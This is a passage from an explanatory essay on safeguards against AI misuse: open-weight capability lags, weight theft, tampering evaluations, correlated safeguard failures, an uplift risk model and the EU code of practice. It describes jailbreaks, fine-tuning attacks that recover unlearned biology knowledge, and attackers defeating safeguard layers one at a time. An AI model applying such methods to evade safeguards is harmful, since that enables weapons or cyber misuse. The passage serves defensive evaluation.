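The baseline has risen quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

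The estimated lag between closed and open-weight models is somewhat longer for hacking. In July the AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models and put the lag at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
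|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models.

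Government evaluators have confirmed that the hacking ability is substantial. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. On this measure, restricting access to Mythos 5 gave defenders about five months before a comparable model became public.

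The gap seems wider in writing exploits, which is a separate skill. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

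A model behind the frontier can still do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to write working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the British institute's warning that such models are cheap to run and leave defenders less time to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing hacking risk covers certain closed models but apparently no open-weight ones.

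These evaluations cover hacking, and it is less clear how capable such models are in biology. Amazon Ergo matches the general score of Claude Fable 5, which could significantly help someone build weapons, according to Anthropic's tests. Similar general scores don't prove similar skill in virology, especially if a developer has filtered its training data well. But premise 4 puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it needs to run tests like OpenAI's before publishing the weights.

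### Stolen weights

A stolen closed model is in the same position as an open-weight one, except that the developer may not know a copy exists. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a thief who took Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

The main framework for judging protection against theft comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which proposed five security levels in 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop:

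| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not claim they could stop the most capable states. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At five megabytes per second, copying it out would take more than four and a half days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit helps against both insiders and outsiders, but stopping an insider who can change the limit or carry out a storage device requires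 other controls.

The value of stolen weights depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. If they do so within three to seven months, a criminal who steals the weights of the best closed model now available to the public gains a lead of about that length. A state might value those months highly, and it would gain more by stealing a stronger model that its developer had never released.

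## Designing safeguards for a capability presumed present

A developer that keeps control of its weights still has to show that the model is safe to offer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, describes how to do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that it can and argues that the safeguards will keep people from using the ability. If premise 4 is right, a developer needs a control case unless its tests are good enough to support an inability case. Either way, it has to find out what the model can do without restrictions.

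### Testing with the safeguards off

Testers who want to know what the model can do without its safeguards have to switch off the gates, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, fine-tune it on the dangerous subject, and give it the tools an attacker would have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, recommends testing the complete agent with its tools rather than the base model alone.

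Every such test gives only a lower bound, because another attack might bring out more. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much the choice of attack matters. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight copies during each run and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with eleven attacks. Five used prompts designed to work on any question. The other six tampered with the model's activations or weights, for instance by fine-tuning for up to 16 steps on at most 128 examples.

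The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology. These are the results for the best version from four of the methods:

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Testing with prompts alone would have put the circuit-breaking model's score at 28%, barely above guessing, although tampering could raise it to 66%. Only TAR resisted the tampering, and the TAR models often produced text that wasn't fluent. Some of the fine-tuning used papers on dangerous biology, which may have taught the models a little, but 128 short extracts could hardly account for gains this large.

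Prompt attacks miss so much partly because there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. Tampering also took less computation than the best prompt searches.

Tampering tests are useful even for a hosted model whose users can't change the weights. Testers can't try a jailbreak that hasn't been invented, but fine-tuning gives some idea of how much of the capability one might recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the AI Security Institute on 60 of the models. It therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a jailbreak could recover, though not a guaranteed upper limit. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models came from one small original.

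Public reporting of such tests is patchy. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the fullest example. Anthropic's researchers have described a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, as part of their work on jailbreaks. According to Che and colleagues, Meta reported no tampering tests before it published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many of the attacks in one toolkit that measures a model's harmfulness and general ability afterwards, so developers no longer have to build the tests from scratch.

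### What three layers add up to

The value of defence-in-depth depends on whether the layers fail on the same attempts.

Suppose refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one trick accounts for every failure of all three, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. In general:

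P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed) × P(third misses | first two missed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Even a rare shared weakness has a large effect. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attempts overall, but 2% of attempts use a trick that beats every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest. About 2.05% of attempts then get through, some 20 times as many as with full independence. Adding layers with the same weakness can't bring the figure below 2%, and it will rise as attackers pass the trick around.

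Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the attacker must beat all three layers at once. If the system reveals which layer stopped a request, the attacker can work on them one at a time. That takes about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all, instead of about 1,000, provided the tricks still work when combined in one prompt. A developer can prevent this by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. But then an honest virologist won't learn that a credential would have unlocked the answer, as they would under Wybitul's access control scheme.

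The evidence on each safeguard suggests which ones are likely to fail together:

| What the attacker has | Likely to fail together | May still work |
|---|---|---|
| A disguised request | Refusal training, text classifiers | Probes, account monitoring, identity checks |
| A project split into harmless-looking questions | Refusal training, classifiers, probes | Monitoring across conversations, identity checks |
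| A stolen verified account | Identity checks, and classifiers relaxed for that account | Monitoring, blocks that apply to every user |
| The weights | Every gate, and refusal training | Filtering of the pretraining data |

The last row is the most serious because so many layers fail at once. A company could add a dozen gates without gaining any protection against theft.

Tests can overlap, just as layers do. Che and colleagues compared how well their eleven attacks worked across the 65 models and found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation. Withstanding five similar attacks is therefore closer to passing one test than five.

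The Frontier Model Forum advises testing safeguards both individually and together. Testing a safeguard alone can locate a weakness, but the conditional probabilities in the formula can only be estimated by testing safeguards together. For instance, nobody could have known from separate error rates that Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier would complement each other.

The five kinds of safeguard that GovAI lists also differ in how well they have been tested. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* argues for combining safeguards, but that argument does not show that each one works. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment than on limiting what a model can do, because they can implement and assess those safeguards more reliably.

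The published evidence mostly supports this, since classifiers have had far more realistic tests than filtering or identity checks have. But a safeguard that is easy to assess isn't necessarily strong, as post-training shows, having been tested many times and failed most of those tests.

### Running the gates after release

The developer has to act on patterns in a user's requests to catch a project split across conversations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities.

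The developer can only find patterns in records it has kept. Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days for the Mythos models covers a two-week project, but someone who asked one revealing question every five weeks would never have two on file at once unless the company kept flagged exchanges for longer. Longer retention puts honest users' unpublished research at greater risk of a leak. One compromise would be to keep a brief record of each flag for a year or more and delete the full text much sooner.

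The hypothetical developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. It adds each one to its training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. If a new universal jailbreak appeared every 30 days and the developer fixed each within a day, attackers would have a working one about 3% of the time. If each fix took two weeks, they would have one nearly half the time.

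Daily repair may be hard. After Amazon's report, Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks. A classifier retrained in a hurry will probably also block too much at first, as Anthropic's new one did.

If a classifier isn't precise enough at launch, developers can start with a broad gate or delay the model. Anthropic's broad gate on biology let people with no interest in the subject use Fable 5 while the company worked on a narrower one. A company that launches with a broad gate can also learn from the requests its classifier wrongly flags, and it can withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong.

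However, a broad gate covers only subjects somebody has thought to gate. A biology filter would not have blocked Mythos Preview's unplanned hacking ability. If a developer hasn't tested thoroughly for such surprises, delaying release is safer. Delay is also safer for open-weight models, since the developer can't put a broad gate around them or take them back after release.

### Turning hours of effort into an estimate of risk

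Suppose a tester needs 40 hours to break a safeguard. That figure alone doesn't tell a company whether to release the model. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn it into an estimate of harm:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, tries to get answers. The developer records how long each member takes and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's).
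3. Banning the testers would keep interrupting the work, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), the total time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.
5. An "uplift model" converts this time into expected harm.

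The uplift model calculates the risk in a year as:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is the difference between R calculated for a world without the developer's assistant and R calculated for a world with the guarded assistant.

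Safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day, then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but E(r) days later.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack, and only those who finish the project have a chance of success, which is 10%. With an unguarded model, the project takes 90 requests at three a day, or 30 days, and 20% of attackers would persist that long. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and only 4% would persist for 90, the expected number falls to 0.2. With no assistant, the project takes even longer, 1% persist, and the number is 0.05. The guarded model's uplift is therefore 0.15 successes a year, compared with 0.95 for the unguarded one.

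The argument also has to hold after release, when anyone might publish a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures and found that the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because attackers who had just obtained the jailbreak still needed time to complete their projects. The developer in their example promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves some room for error.

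The weakest step is converting time into a number of attackers. A red team can measure the 60 days, but no test shows how many would-be attackers would persist for 90, so experts have to guess. If 12% would persist instead of 4%, the uplift in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.55.

Sixty days may also be a large overestimate. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Once an attacker has one, each further request takes almost no effort, so E(r) stays near six hours however large r becomes, and the project takes just over 30 days instead of 90. A novice would need much longer to find a universal jailbreak but might get it from someone else. Bans and fast repairs would then have to provide nearly all the delay.

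Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and list its assumptions, "some of which are false", though they argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that an assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, but a very capable model might let a novice do something they would never have managed otherwise. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, whereas Anthropic describes the people in its suspected weapons cases as working scientists. The paper leaves open the problem of harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

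The comparison with a world without the assistant, like Anthropic's jailbreak scale, has a baseline that moves. In that world, an attacker could still turn to any poorly guarded rival, a possibility FAR.AI raises in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and each such rival makes the guarded model's uplift look smaller.

The method is better at comparing safeguards than at proving that a risk is below a given number. The guesses for a and D multiply the result for every safeguard equally, so they can be badly wrong without changing which safeguard lowers the risk most. A developer could use the method to decide, for example, whether to spend money on faster repairs or stricter identity checks.

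### What the EU code asks for

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to produce something close to a safety case. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. CSET suggests that the code's safety chapter may also influence what people expect of developers outside Europe.

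Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories set measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capability, and proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that tests missed some of the model's abilities and that people will get around its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then reassess the risk.

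The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks to a degree that suits the developer's plans for releasing the model. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model. Testers have tried to bring out the full abilities of that model, which is much like testing with the safeguards off. Signatories update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if a serious incident or other event undermines its reasoning. They can send it through a secure channel instead of publishing it, so outsiders may never see the results.

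These demands are sensible, but each company proposes and justifies its own definition of acceptable risk. A developer with a high tolerance for risk could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office challenged its reasoning.

The code also exempts a model from its rules on theft if some open-weight model is more capable. That makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the exemption covers stronger models as open-weight ones improve, and an exempt model could still be better than the open-weight one at a particular dangerous task.

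### Keeping a model inside the company

Signatories have to judge the risk of developing and using a model as well as the risk of selling it. That has become more important because many employees at the leading companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some employees want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. They mostly fear models that people can't control, but a similar argument can be made about misuse.

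If one successful attack could kill a million people (D in the uplift model), an uplift of 0.15 successes a year means 150,000 expected deaths a year. A gate that cut the uplift to a thousandth of that would still leave 150 a year, and no published test comes close to showing that any gate is that reliable. Someone who thinks a model has such a capability could reasonably conclude that nobody should offer the model to the public behind any existing gate.

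Anthropic responded in a statement to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Internal models have already caused harm. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models.

Against misuse by outsiders, though, withholding a model is still a much stronger barrier than a classifier, because it reduces the number of people who can try a jailbreak from millions to the company's own staff. It also denies everyone else the model's benefits. A company could still provide some of them by selling products built on the model without giving customers direct access, which some people in the debate favour. The protection may not last long if open-weight models keep catching up within months.

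If a company keeps a model internal, the main misuse risks are theft and insiders. A highly capable state would especially want to steal a model that is too dangerous to sell. If the company can't protect the weights from such a state, the worst misuse remains possible even when the model is withheld, and the employees who want to stop training have the stronger argument.
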